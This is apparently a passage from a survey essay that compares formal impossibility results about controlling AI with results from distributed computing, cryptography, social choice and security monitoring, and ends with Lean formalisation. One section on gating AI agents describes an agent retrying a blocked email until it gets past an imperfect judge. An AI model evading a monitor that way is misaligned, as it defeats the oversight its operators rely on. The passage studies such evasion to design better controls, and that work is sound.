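A reduction can rank two results even when their requirements differ. Suppose a program *p* is safe if it never performs a forbidden operation. We can write a second program that runs *p* for *n* steps when customer *n* arrives, then answers the customer unless *p* has performed the forbidden operation. The second program answers every customer if and only if *p* is safe. We could therefore use any method for judging whether programs answer every customer to judge safety as well.

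No reduction works in the opposite direction. Pérez-Acle shows this by giving the gatekeeper an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question about whether an ordinary program stops. Safety then becomes decidable, because the gatekeeper can write a second program that runs *p* and stops only if *p* performs the forbidden operation, and ask the oracle whether the second program ever stops.

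Even with the oracle, no program can decide whether every customer gets an answer. The oracle can settle the question for any one customer, but there are infinitely many. More exactly, a program that could decide this for all customers could also decide which programs that use the oracle run forever. Turing's argument applies to those programs too, so no program with the oracle can do that.

An oracle that answers halting questions about programs that consult the first oracle would be enough. The gatekeeper could write a program that uses the first oracle to check the customers one by one and stops if it finds one who never gets an answer. The gatekeeper could then ask the more powerful oracle whether this program stops.

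Checking that a program keeps its secret is exactly as hard as checking that a program answers every customer. Pérez-Acle translates a question about customers into one about secrets by writing a program that publishes 0 forever if its secret is 0. If its secret is 1, the program simulates serving the customers in order and publishes a 0 after each answer. The two secrets produce the same published sequence exactly when every customer gets an answer. There is also a translation in the other direction.

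Nobody can build these oracles, but they can be used to rank problems by difficulty. The impossibility results for confidentiality and for answering every customer hold even if the gatekeeper has a halting oracle, but the result for safety does not. In terms of the rule, the first two results cover a larger set of controllers.

### Two meanings of "controllable"

Yampolskiy concluded that advanced AI is uncontrollable, while Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B was fully controllable on formality when the user gave it examples. These findings may answer different questions. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, lists "uncontrollability of dynamical systems" and "uncontrollability of AI" as separate results with different mechanisms, indistinguishability for the first and deduction for the second. But it also says that control usually aims at output controllability,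 the property that Cheng and colleagues estimate, which makes it natural to read the findings as opposite answers to one question.

The survey defines control as bringing a system into a desired set of states. No state fulfils the order "Disobey!", so the desired set is empty and no controller of any system could reach it. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that requests for formality 0 and formality 1 do have solutions. The two conclusions are compatible, because Qwen3-4B can produce every level of formality and still be unable to fulfil "Disobey!". Melo and colleagues' result about one given network is also compatible with Trakhtenbrot's theorem about all finite structures.

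Two results contradict each other only if they use the same requirement and the same standard of success. For example, a proof that no language model can reach every level of formality within five turns would contradict the measurements of Qwen3-4B, so one of the two would have to be wrong.

The failure of SmolLM3-3B does not support Yampolskiy either, and it shows less than the definition of controllability suggests. According to Cheng and colleagues, their estimate always includes every value that the model can reach from at least 90 percent of openings. But their procedure keeps only values that the model reached from all the sampled openings, so even a value reachable from 98 percent of openings has only a 32 percent chance of being kept when 57 are sampled at random. The finding therefore means that SmolLM3-3B failed to reach some level from at least one sampled opening, using messages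 like those in the test. It doesn't show that the model fails from more than a tenth of all openings.

The standards of success also differ in what they require a user to know. Cheng and colleagues ask whether a suitable message exists, not how to choose it. Yampolskiy wants people to remain in control, so a suitable message that nobody can find would not meet his standard.

### One obstruction or five?

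Writers also disagree about how many separate obstacles there are. In the paper that applies Trakhtenbrot's theorem to alignment, the limits on checking fixed systems, self-modifying systems and AI supervisors all come from one obstruction, which the paper identifies with Rice's theorem. Agarwal counts two "structurally independent" impossibilities. Yao claims support from "five independent domains", and *Impossibility Results in AI* sorts its results by five mechanisms.

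These counts conflict only if everyone agrees on when two obstacles are the same. A reasonable test is whether a method for overcoming either one would also overcome the other. To support the claim of a single obstruction, one would need to reduce the halting problem to each limit and each limit to the halting problem. The claim of five independent mechanisms would require showing, for each of the ten pairs, that removing either obstacle leaves the other in place.

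The paper with the single obstruction proves only one of the two reductions it needs for self-modification. It shows that a method for predicting whether a change preserves a system's safety status would also solve the halting problem. But in its own example, the prediction depends on whether a program stops on every input, which is Pérez-Acle's requirement that every customer get an answer. A halting oracle cannot decide this, so there is no reduction back to the halting problem. Rice's theorem applies to both questions, but it doesn't make them equally hard.

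The same paper treats the limits of finite testing as another form of the obstruction. They are even more clearly a different obstacle, because access to the code removes them and a halting oracle does not. Suppose a model is a table with a billion entries, one of which is harmful. An inspector can find that entry by reading the table, but a tester who can only try a million random inputs has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. A halting oracle would not help the tester, who has no code to ask it about. In HaltHarm, an inspector who can read all the code still cannot decide which runs are harmful, but could with a halting oracle.

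Many of the proofs share a technique. *Impossibility Results in AI* notes that most of the deductive results rest on Lawvere's fixed-point theorem, which covers the arguments by self-reference that Cantor and Turing used. But proofs that share a technique can reveal different obstacles. Pérez-Acle uses a program that consults its gatekeeper and then does the opposite, both for gatekeepers with a time limit and for those without one. In the first case, running the program for its whole time limit solves the problem, but this method fails in the second case because there is no final step to wait for.

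The survey's five mechanisms are not independent either. The survey introduces indistinguishability as a special case of induction and lists unlearnability under both deduction and intractability. It also groups all five under "capacity disparity", meaning that the things a method has to connect differ in size. So the survey also has a single obstruction, though in a looser sense.

A counting argument in Pérez-Acle's appendix shows that a difference in size proves little by itself. Any fixed language contains only as many rulebooks as there are whole numbers, but there are far more ways to divide programs into permitted and forbidden ones, so every language fails to describe some division. The argument does not identify a division that anyone cares about, and no division is indescribable in every language, because somebody could always invent a language with a word for it. Ordinary arithmetic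 can describe the set of safe programs exactly in one short formula. Pérez-Acle needs a reduction from the halting problem to prove that no procedure confirms membership in that set.

### What existing comparisons measure

Pérez-Acle compares his paper with eight earlier works or groups of works in a table with eight columns, including confidentiality, time limits and the size of the programs that a rulebook omits. Only his paper has a mark in every column, but he chose the columns, and they correspond to what his paper proves.

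Rice's theorem has no marks in this table, although it covers every non-trivial property of the functions that programs compute. One column is for the requirement to answer every customer, and the theorem shows that no program can decide which programs meet it. Pérez-Acle leaves its row empty because the theorem does not show whether violations or compliance can be confirmed. That is fair for his question, but someone who wants one theorem for many requirements would still start with Rice's. The comparison depends on which columns are chosen, and if they were learned models, groups of agents and resistance to shutdown, Pérez-Acle's row would be the empty one. Nayebi's comparison of alignment frameworks on ten features has the same weakness, since his own framework has all ten.

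The text around the table contains a better comparison. When a gatekeeper must admit every safe program, Pérez-Acle's theorem on gatekeepers gives the same answer as an earlier theorem by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider about judging programs in advance. His theorem also covers gatekeepers that may reject some safe programs, so it is logically stronger and includes the earlier theorem as a special case.

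*Impossibility Results in AI* groups results by cause but does not rank them. It classes both Arrow's theorem on voting and its own theorem on accidentally copied agents as tradeoffs, but neither implies the other. The survey does claim logical relations between some results, sometimes wrongly. For example, it describes the containment theorem as a corollary of Rice's theorem, but Rice's theorem does not cover harmful events, and Alfonseca and colleagues did not use it in their proof.

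### What an informal claim loses in the table

Informal claims are harder to compare because each can have several seven-part readings. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao argues that safety-critical engineering relies on listing every way a system can fail. He concludes that no system can be both an AI and safety-critical. This sentence has at least five readings:

| Reading | Status |
|---|---|
| If engineers can list every failure of a safety-critical system, and nobody can do so for an AI, then no system is both. | true by definition |
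| No AI system does a job in which its failure could kill someone. | false, because some cars use learned models to detect pedestrians |
| Nobody can prove a system safe without listing its failures. | false, because an invariant can rule out all violations at once |
| Nobody can test a large language model on every possible input. | true in practice |
| Nobody will ever prove that a generally useful AI system is safe. | open |

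The first reading is irrefutable, but we learn nothing about any machine from it. It also fits badly with Yao's advice to limit AI systems to what people can still verify, which makes sense only if some AI systems are verifiable. None of Yao's theorems proves the open reading, which is probably the one that matters most to readers.

A general claim may also rest on results about different tasks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Agarwal's result on verifying models, a paper on the computational difficulty of filtering, and work on aggregation problems in machine ethics. Checking a finished model, filtering what passes through it and combining many people's values involve different powers and different requirements. Even if each task is impossible in general, it might still be possible to build a particular system that meets one agreed requirement.

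Choosing a single reading of a claim makes it checkable but can leave out what made it worth considering. Landry and Ellen's argument about self-sufficient machinery needs at least two rows, because "uncontainability" and "convergence" have different standards of success. Neither row has a place for their proposed mechanism, in which safeguards remove the harmful variants they can detect and leave the rest to spread. The seven parts record what someone claims, not why it might happen. The mechanism could be real, and engineers might need to guard against it, even if both claims were false.

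## Why do other fields have agreed frameworks when AI control does not?

Researchers in distributed computing, the study of separate processes that have to cooperate, once found their results just as hard to compare. Starting in the 1960s, Edsger Dijkstra and others published algorithms that let several processes take turns using one resource, such as a printer. According to Lynch's *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (1989), these researchers worked without a formal model, and each new algorithm solved a slightly different problem.

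That changed in 1976, when Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard tried to prove an impossibility result about two processes that take turns fairly by reading and changing one shared variable. Their best solution needed a variable with three possible values, and they wanted to prove that two were too few. Anyone can present an algorithm without defining the term, but a proof that no algorithm works needs that definition, as well as an exact definition of success.

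Success was harder to define. No system can keep granting the resource if a process stops while holding it, so the definition could only require the system to keep granting the resource as long as each process gives it back. Cremers and Hibbard also had to specify who controls each action. Otherwise an algorithm could succeed by preventing processes from asking for the resource, much as a controller can make AI safe by disabling every run.

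Lynch and two colleagues later simplified these definitions and extended the result to *n* processes. The number of values the variable needs depends on what "fair" means. It needs at least *n* + 1 if there is a limit on how often others may overtake a waiting process, but about *n*/2 are enough if every process only has to get its turn eventually. The group found the algorithm for the second case while trying to prove that no such algorithm existed. By 1989 Lynch had counted more than 100 impossibility proofs in the field, all of which rely on the fact that each process has access only to local information.

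### One theorem and three ways around it

The best-known of these proofs is by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985). Several processes each start with a 0 or a 1 and exchange messages until they settle on a common value. Databases face this problem when several machines must either all save a transaction or all discard it. The theorem is that no protocol can guarantee a decision under three assumptions:

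- The processes are deterministic.
- There is no limit on how slow a process or a message may be, and the processes share no clock.
- One process may stop without warning, and the others cannot tell whether it has stopped or is only slow.

Everything else in the model favours the protocol. The network never loses or corrupts a message, and the protocol succeeds if even one process decides, provided that no two processes ever decide differently. The proof has four steps:

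1. Call a situation open if both decisions are still possible.
2. Some starting situation is open. If none were, we could change the starting values one process at a time and find two starts that differ in a single process, one of which must end in 0 and the other in 1. If that process stops immediately, the others cannot tell the two starts apart, so they reach the same decision from both.
3. From any open situation, the network can deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some other steps, and leave the situation open. If it could not, the decision would at some point depend entirely on what one process does next. But the others must be able to decide even if that process stops, and they cannot know what it would have done.
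4. Repeat step 3 forever. Every message arrives and every process keeps working, but nobody decides.

No process actually stops in step 4, so the mere possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a guarantee. Harvard's *Failure detectors*, a set of lecture notes, raises the obvious question of how Google can work at all. The answer is that real servers have clocks and random numbers, which the theorem's processes lack. Because Fischer and colleagues had stated their assumptions, other researchers could change them one at a time:

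| Original assumption | Replacement | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| deterministic processes | processes may flip coins | a decision with probability 1 |
| no limits on delay | limits exist, but nobody knows them in advance | a guaranteed decision, if few enough processes fail |
| no way to detect a crash | each process has a fallible list of suspects | a guaranteed decision, if the lists eventually become accurate enough |

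*On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* (Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, 1987) turned the assumptions into five yes-or-no parameters, such as whether message delays have a limit and whether messages arrive in the order in which processes sent them. It worked out how many crashes a protocol can survive in each of the 32 combinations. Delivering messages in order helps if a process can send to all the others at once, but making all processes run at the same speed does not help by itself. Four minimal combinations allow any number of crashes. Weakening any one parameter in these combinations leaves a system that cannot survive two crashes, and sometimes not even one.

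The second replacement in the table comes from Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988). The paper won the Dijkstra Prize in 2007, and the citation published by DISC, a distributed computing conference, credited it with giving engineers the right tool for building fault-tolerant systems.

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), modelled their system on the 1985 one and added the lists of suspects. In a typical design, every process regularly sends a message that it is alive. If one is silent for too long, the others suspect it. If it then reappears, they remove it from their lists and wait longer next time. The lists may always contain some mistakes. If a majority of processes keep working, they can still reach a decision as long as each crashed process is eventually suspected permanently by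 at least one working process, and at least one working process is eventually no longer suspected by any of the others. If the lists never become this accurate, the processes may fail to decide, but they will not make conflicting decisions.

Chandra and Toueg also ranked these detectors by reduction, counting one detector as at least as strong as another if an algorithm can turn the first into the second. This ranking cut eight classes of detector to four and connected their work with earlier papers, which had examined at least 34 timing models separately.

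### Two definitions of a hidden program

Cryptographers had a similar experience with program obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but its code reveals as little as possible. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues gave two exact meanings to "as little as possible" in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*.

Under the stronger definition, people can efficiently learn from obfuscated code only what they could also learn by running the program inside a sealed box. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. Their proof uses two programs, C and D. C outputs a secret value *b* when its input is a secret value *a*, and outputs 0 otherwise. D takes a program as input, runs it on *a*, and returns 1 if the result is *b*. Anyone who has working code for both can give C's code to D and get 1. If someone replaces C with a program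 that always outputs 0, the same test gives 0. But a person who can only use sealed boxes would have to guess the secrets to notice the replacement. So even obfuscated code lets people learn something that they could not efficiently learn from sealed boxes.

The weaker definition requires that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which of them the obfuscated code came from. The proof does not apply to this definition, because C and the program that always outputs 0 compute different functions. In 2013 Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed a way to meet the definition, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai met it using assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for years.

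The 2001 theorem is still true, but if it had left "obfuscation" undefined, the later constructions would have looked like a refutation. Readers of the containment theorem face the same confusion, because "containment" there means sorting harmful runs from harmless ones without error.

### Conditions that a computer can search

Arrow's theorem on voting shows another benefit of explicit assumptions. With three or more options, no voting method meets all of these conditions:

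- It accepts every combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter prefers *x* to *y*, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- No single voter always determines the group's ranking.

Researchers have used computers both to check the proof and to look for similar results. Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin showed in 2009 that the theorem follows from the case of two voters and three options. If we ignore ties, each voter has six possible rankings, which makes 36 combinations and 6³⁶, or about 10²⁸, voting methods. That is too many to check one by one, but a program that solves logical constraints can rule them all out.

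Christian Geist and Ulle Endriss went further in 2011. They gave a computer 20 conditions from the literature on a related problem, how to rank sets of options given a ranking of the individual options. The computer searched for combinations of conditions that cannot all hold at once and found 84 impossibility theorems, some of them new.

*Impossibility Results in AI* mentions searches of this kind and recommends treating AI safety as a constraint satisfaction problem, but its own definitions are too informal for a computer to search. Social choice theorists agree on what each of Arrow's conditions means. That is enough for a search, even though they still disagree about which conditions a good voting method should meet, including the third.

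### Which policies can a controller enforce?

Computer security has the closest existing model of a controller that governs a program. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a policy. He defined a policy as any condition on the set of all the program's possible runs. The definition does not mention monitors, because a definition based on what monitors can do would have made his theorem a tautology. He then proved that a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy has three features:

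1. It judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other runs.
2. Once it rejects the beginning of a run, it rejects every continuation.
3. It rejects every bad run after a finite number of steps.

The policy "send no message after reading a file" has all three features, and a monitor with two states can enforce it. "Reveal no secrets" lacks the first, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have output if the secret had been different. "Every user eventually gets access" lacks the third, but adding a maximum waiting time fixes this.

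Schneider left open how much more a controller could do if it could read the program or change it. With Kevin Hamlen and Greg Morrisett, he answered this in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006). A rewriter R turns any program M into a new program R(M). It enforces a policy if R(M) always obeys the policy and, whenever M already obeyed it, R(M) is equivalent to M. The table compares the three kinds of controller, counting programs as equivalent if they behave the same:

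| Policy | Check before running | Monitor | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop within 100 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| never write to the disk's boot sector | no | yes | yes |
| behave as if a certain secret file did not exist | no | no | yes |
| stop on at least one input | no | no | no |

Nobody can decide in general whether a program would react to the secret file, but a rewriter can prevent the reaction without deciding this. It changes the program so that the file no longer appears in any directory listing. This stops the program from reacting to the file, and doesn't change its behavior if it would have ignored the file anyway.

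Hamlen and colleagues also corrected Schneider's theory. His three features, together with a condition on computability, were too broad a test of what monitors can enforce, though later work had treated them as exact. Suppose a service lends a resource to programs and cannot take it back, and the policy is that a program must never use the resource after announcing that it has finished. A monitor detects a violation only when the program uses the resource again, and by then the service may have lent it to somebody else. This policy passes the earlier test, although no monitor can enforce it in time. The corrected test also requires that a rewriter be able to enforce the policy.

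Their model covers nearly every part of a seven-part statement. It separates a program's visible events from its private workspace, so a reader can tell whether a controller fails because it cannot see enough or because it cannot compute enough. Ten years before Alfonseca and colleagues posted their containment theorem, the paper contained both the theorem's link to the halting problem and the most practical response to the result, monitoring a program instead of judging it in advance.

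### What the security model lacks for learned systems

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents that use software tools. Its example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules. It must not email personal data to unapproved recipients, exceed a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient, or send anything after the user revokes its access. The last two rules fit the older theory, because a gate can enforce the limit with a counter for each recipient and the revocation with a switch. The first rule does not fit, because no exact test exists for whether a text contains personal data, so the gate has to rely on a judge that sometimes makes mistakes.

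Agents also pose other problems for the theory. Their actions may be irreversible and can carry unlimited data, and hostile text from outside can influence what they do. Ray has no single theorem that covers all these problems, so he treats them in separate models.

If the judge is always right, much of the older theory still holds, and a gate can enforce exactly the policies whose violations it can recognise from a finite record of actions. But irreversibility still matters. For example, a gate that must allow or block each action at once cannot enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because the payment comes first. A controller that can hold a payment back until the confirmation arrives can enforce this rule.

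If the judge can be wrong, the gate has to trade one kind of mistake for another. Suppose 100 of 10,000 emails break the rule on personal data, and the judge misses 5 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. The gate then lets through 5 bad emails and blocks 198 harmless ones. A stricter setting would let through fewer bad emails but block more harmless ones. Ray proves that any given information has a best possible trade-off, which no combination of judges using the same information can improve on.

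That result holds only if blocking an action does not change what the agent does next. But an agent may rewrite a blocked email and try again. If each version independently has a 5 percent chance of getting past the judge, an agent that makes up to 20 attempts has a 64 percent chance of sending the email. Ray shows that tests run without the gate may not reveal how the agent will respond to it. Schneider's theory avoids this problem because a policy that a monitor can check exactly stays enforced however the program reacts.

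Like supervisory control, the theory fits the software around an AI better than the AI itself, for two reasons. A rewriter must leave obedient programs equivalent to what they were, and researchers have no agreed test for whether a retrained network is equivalent to the original. The theory also needs a list of events with fixed meanings, such as writing to a disk, but a change in a network's activations usually has no fixed meaning.

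### Testing the explanations

The lack of an agreed definition of harm explains why no theorem can settle whether AI will be harmful, but it doesn't explain why theorems about AI are so hard to compare. Alfonseca and colleagues left their harmful operation undefined, and Pérez-Acle warns that his forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm". But security researchers had no agreed definition of "secure" either, and Schneider was still able to let the policy vary and ask which policies a monitor could enforce.

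A better explanation is that AI control has no agreed model of the system being controlled. In distributed computing, Dolev and colleagues extended the formal model of 1985, and Chandra and Toueg based theirs on it too. The eight results about AI in the earlier comparison instead concern programs, trained models, people and ideal agents. Distributed computing also had variety, with dozens of timing models, but those models differed in a few named parameters. Nobody has found parameters that would turn a model of a program that may run forever into a model of Nayebi's agents, which exchange messages about a finite set of states. Such parameters may exist, or "AI control" may cover several problems that need separate models.

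A third explanation is that researchers on AI control come from separate disciplines. The four main papers on consensus, from 1985, 1987, 1988 and 1996, all appeared in the *Journal of the ACM*, and Lynch, Dwork and Stockmeyer each co-wrote two of them. In AI control, by contrast, the containment theorem appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Melo and colleagues' result in *Scientific Reports*, and Arvan's argument in *Scientific American*, while Ellen published his online.

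Citations show a similar separation. Ray's discussion of related work covers Schneider's theory and its successors in detail but does not mention the containment theorem. The main table of *Impossibility Results in AI* lists 44 results, including the containment theorem but not the security results or the consensus theorem. Pérez-Acle cites the containment theorem, Hamlen and colleagues, Melo and colleagues, and Ray, but not Nayebi or Armstrong and Mindermann. So researchers who study programs and gates have begun to connect their work, while those who study preferences and agreement remain apart. However, this evidence comes from only a few reference lists, and it is a conjecture that separate disciplines caused the lack of a framework.

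Perhaps there is also a trade-off between generality and relevance. The containment theorem covers every program, but we learn little from it about any particular one. The measurements of SmolLM3-3B are informative about that model but not much about others. Fischer and colleagues largely avoided this trade-off by proving that even an easy task is impossible on a perfect network with only one crash, so their proof also covers harder tasks and worse networks. Alfonseca and colleagues instead set a hard task, requiring their controller to judge every program without ever making a mistake. An impossibility theorem that gave the controller more power and an easier task could be both general and relevant, but nobody knows whether such theorems exist for AI systems that people would want to use.

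The scarcity of reductions between papers is probably more a consequence of the missing framework than a cause of it. Nobody can write a reduction until both problems have exact definitions. Chandra and Toueg could prove that reaching consensus is equivalent to delivering the same messages to every process in the same order because they had defined both tasks in one model. A few reductions may give other authors a reason to adopt the same model, but this is also a conjecture.

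Finally, the field may be too young to have an agreed framework. About 11 years passed between Dijkstra's first algorithm for taking turns, in 1965, and the work of Cremers and Hibbard. Cryptographers took 19 years to get from the weaker definition of obfuscation to a construction based on well-studied assumptions. AI control is not late by these standards, since the first version of the containment theorem dates from 2016 and five of the eight results in the earlier comparison are from 2025 or 2026.

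But time alone does not produce a framework. Distributed computing got its first formal model because two researchers needed one for a proof. Researchers in AI control have had the same need for a decade, and most have built their own formal models.

The history gives a reason not to fix a standard too early. Lynch and colleagues found Cremers and Hibbard's definitions too awkward to use and had to rework them. Even then, the model took up so much of their paper that Lynch thought it might put readers off. In computer security, researchers took six years after Schneider's paper to discover that the accepted test let through policies no monitor could enforce. If engineers had used that test to certify products in the meantime, they would have certified some for protection the products could not give.

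## What does a proof checker settle, and what does it leave open?

Two of the proofs discussed earlier, one by Fox and one by Yao, fail because they get the order of quantifiers wrong. A proof checker such as Lean, the most popular among mathematicians, would have rejected both.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean uses the same language for definitions, statements and proofs. This example contains one of each:

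```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

theorem even_add (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨l, hl⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨k + l, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines a number as even if it equals k + k for some k. The next two lines, up to the `:=`, state that the sum of two even numbers is even. The rest is the proof, which takes the numbers k and l whose doubles are m and n and shows that m + n is the double of k + l. The command `omega` runs a program that fills in the arithmetic. The safety proof for the counter that never reads 7 relies mainly on the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even.

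In Lean, every statement is a type, just as "whole number" is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Commands such as `omega` build the object, and a small program called the kernel checks that it has the right type. If `omega` has a bug or an AI writes an invalid proof, the kernel should reject the result, so readers need to trust only the kernel. Lean's creator adds in a talk that people can also export proofs and check them with other programs (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*).

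Lean also lets an author skip a proof by writing `sorry` in its place or by declaring the statement an `axiom`. It can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

### What AI systems can now formalise

Writing proofs in this much detail used to take experts a long time, but AI now does most of the writing. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. About 45 percent came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long.

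Most proofs about AI control are much shorter than that, so checking them is no longer the main obstacle. It is harder to make sure that the formal statement means what the author says it means. Xena gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because ℕ includes 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove it would find the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and doesn't reveal it.

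The code may also prove something other than the paper's main theorem. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the main result. In one paper, the claimed result is a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main Lean theorem is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Kang and Kim note that OpenAI's catalogue of formal proofs listed its review status as unchecked.

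Reading a formal statement can be a large job. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains definitions that human experts have checked, but one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 further lines of definitions. Researchers on AI control have no agreed definitions to put in a library. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large formalisation effort but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

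Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until the kernel accepts it. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not follow the written one. If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the theorem is still true. But the written argument matters to an engineer who wants to know which assumption to change, and the Lean proof does not show that this argument is correct.

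Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem. That result concerns a general method for all texts, so it doesn't rule out a person checking that one short statement matches what its author meant.

### A definition that contains its conclusion

A few lines of Lean are enough to prove that nobody can control a superintelligence:

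```
variable {System Controller : Type}
variable (controls : Controller → System → Prop)

def Superintelligent (s : System) : Prop :=
  ∀ c : Controller, ¬ controls c s

theorem uncontrollable (s : System)
    (h : Superintelligent controls s) :
    ∀ c : Controller, ¬ controls c s := h
```

The definition counts a system as superintelligent if no controller controls it, and the theorem states that no controller controls a superintelligent system. The whole proof is therefore `h`, the name of the assumption that the system is superintelligent. The kernel accepts the proof, which uses no axioms.

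We learn nothing about any machine from this theorem. If we rename `System` to `Drink`, `Controller` to `Guest` and `controls` to `likes`, the same proof shows that no guest likes a drink that no guest likes. The code also does not show that a superintelligent system exists.

We could avoid the circularity by defining superintelligence without mentioning control, for instance as outperforming every human on a given list of tasks. The one-letter proof would then fail, and the author would have to supply an argument connecting performance to control. Yampolskiy's proof that people cannot predict a smarter system is circular in the same way under one definition of "smarter". Arrow's theorem is not circular, because none of its conditions states that the conditions conflict.

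Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. A theorem might be about an AI that fulfils every order, including "Disobey!". No such AI exists, so Lean will accept a proof that the AI is safe and another that it is dangerous. An author can rule this out by giving an example that meets all the assumptions.

### Three formalised papers

Three recent papers related to AI use Lean in different ways. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, studies how the law might support human oversight of AI. A company can show that its staff really can catch an AI's mistakes by promising to pay a large sum if they fail, but only if courts will enforce the promise. Bauer assumes that courts enforce more than the actual loss only where such promises already separate capable companies from the rest. In his model, if people expect courts to enforce *m* times the loss, courts will move towards enforcing

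D(*m*) = 1 + λF(*m*),

where F(*m*) is the share of cases in which *m* is large enough for promises to separate companies, and λ is the most that courts would add. An equilibrium is a value with D(*m*) = *m*. Since F(1) is 0, *m* = 1 is always an equilibrium.

Bauer's Lean code covers the parts that need only the ordering of values. It proves that a non-decreasing map of this kind has an equilibrium, and that once expectations fall below a certain threshold, restoring the original conditions does not raise them again. It does not cover the condition for a second equilibrium, that λ be at least the minimum of (*m* − 1)/F(*m*), or the formulas for tipping points and recovery times.

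The Lean theorems depend on no axioms, but they still have assumptions. A theorem's own hypotheses, such as that the map is non-decreasing, do not appear in the list of axioms. The checked theorems hold for any quantity that follows such a map, but they do not show that courts follow one. Bauer sets his model's numbers from legal sources instead of estimating them from data, and says he knows of no court that has yet recognised the interest his model relies on.

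*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) studies AI agents that repeatedly revise their own code, and scores each agent's quality from 0 to 1. If an agent starts at 0.4 and improves in every round, its gains can't add up to more than 0.6, so they must shrink towards zero. Lean checks this algebra with no axioms and no missing proofs.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues state their claims about real agents as two explicit hypotheses. The first is that an agent can extend its abilities by rewriting its scaffold (the tools, tests and prompts around the model) while the model stays the same. The second is that each model has a maximum quality that no scaffold can exceed. They say that Lean cannot certify either hypothesis and that both remain empirical claims.

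The conclusion that an agent cannot exceed the maximum just by rewriting its scaffold is close to a restatement of the second hypothesis. Since no score exceeds 1, every model trivially has such a maximum. The hypothesis is informative only if someone can show that a particular model's maximum is low.

They also show that an agent that gains at least a fixed amount in every round will eventually pass any limit. No agent can keep this up if scores stop at 1. Gains of 0.1, for example, would use up the whole scale in ten rounds. The result therefore needs a score with no upper limit, such as the number of tasks solved. A score of *t* after *t* rounds meets the assumption, but a score of 1 − 2⁻ᵗ does not, because its gains shrink toward zero.

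Formalising the work also corrected a mistake. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had conjectured that picking the best answer from several agents could reach a higher maximum than the best single agent. While checking this in Lean, they found a counterexample in which two agents each reach one answer, different but equally good.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalised a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which give each outcome a probability. If someone's preferences satisfy a few axioms, they choose as if maximising the average of some utility function.

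One of Li's printed axioms is too strong. The continuity axiom should require that if *p* is strictly better than *q*, and *q* strictly better than *r*, then some mixture of *p* and *r* is better than *q* and another is worse. Li requires only that *p* be at least as good as *q*, which allows *q* to be *p* itself. Suppose someone prefers a car to a bicycle, and let *p* and *q* both be the car and *r* the bicycle. The printed axiom then requires some gamble between the car and the bicycle to be better than getting the car for certain, but the independence axiom implies that every such gamble is worse. The theorem is still true, but it covers only people who are indifferent between all lotteries, because nobody else can satisfy the printed axioms.

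Li then applies the definitions to AI. The names of three items in the code suggest much more than the code contains:

| Name | Li's explanation | What the printed code contains |
|---|---|---|
| `safetyConstraint` | if a lottery risks catastrophe, the AI prefers some other lottery | some lottery is at least as good as the risky one, which is always true because the risky one itself qualifies |
| `deferencePrinciple` | the AI prefers *p* to *q* if people prefer *p* to everything they would choose *q* over | the same rule with *p* and *q* swapped in the condition, so the AI sides with what people like less |
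| `reward_learning_vnm_compliant` | reward models learned from suitable data have complete and consistent preferences | an axiom, with no proof |

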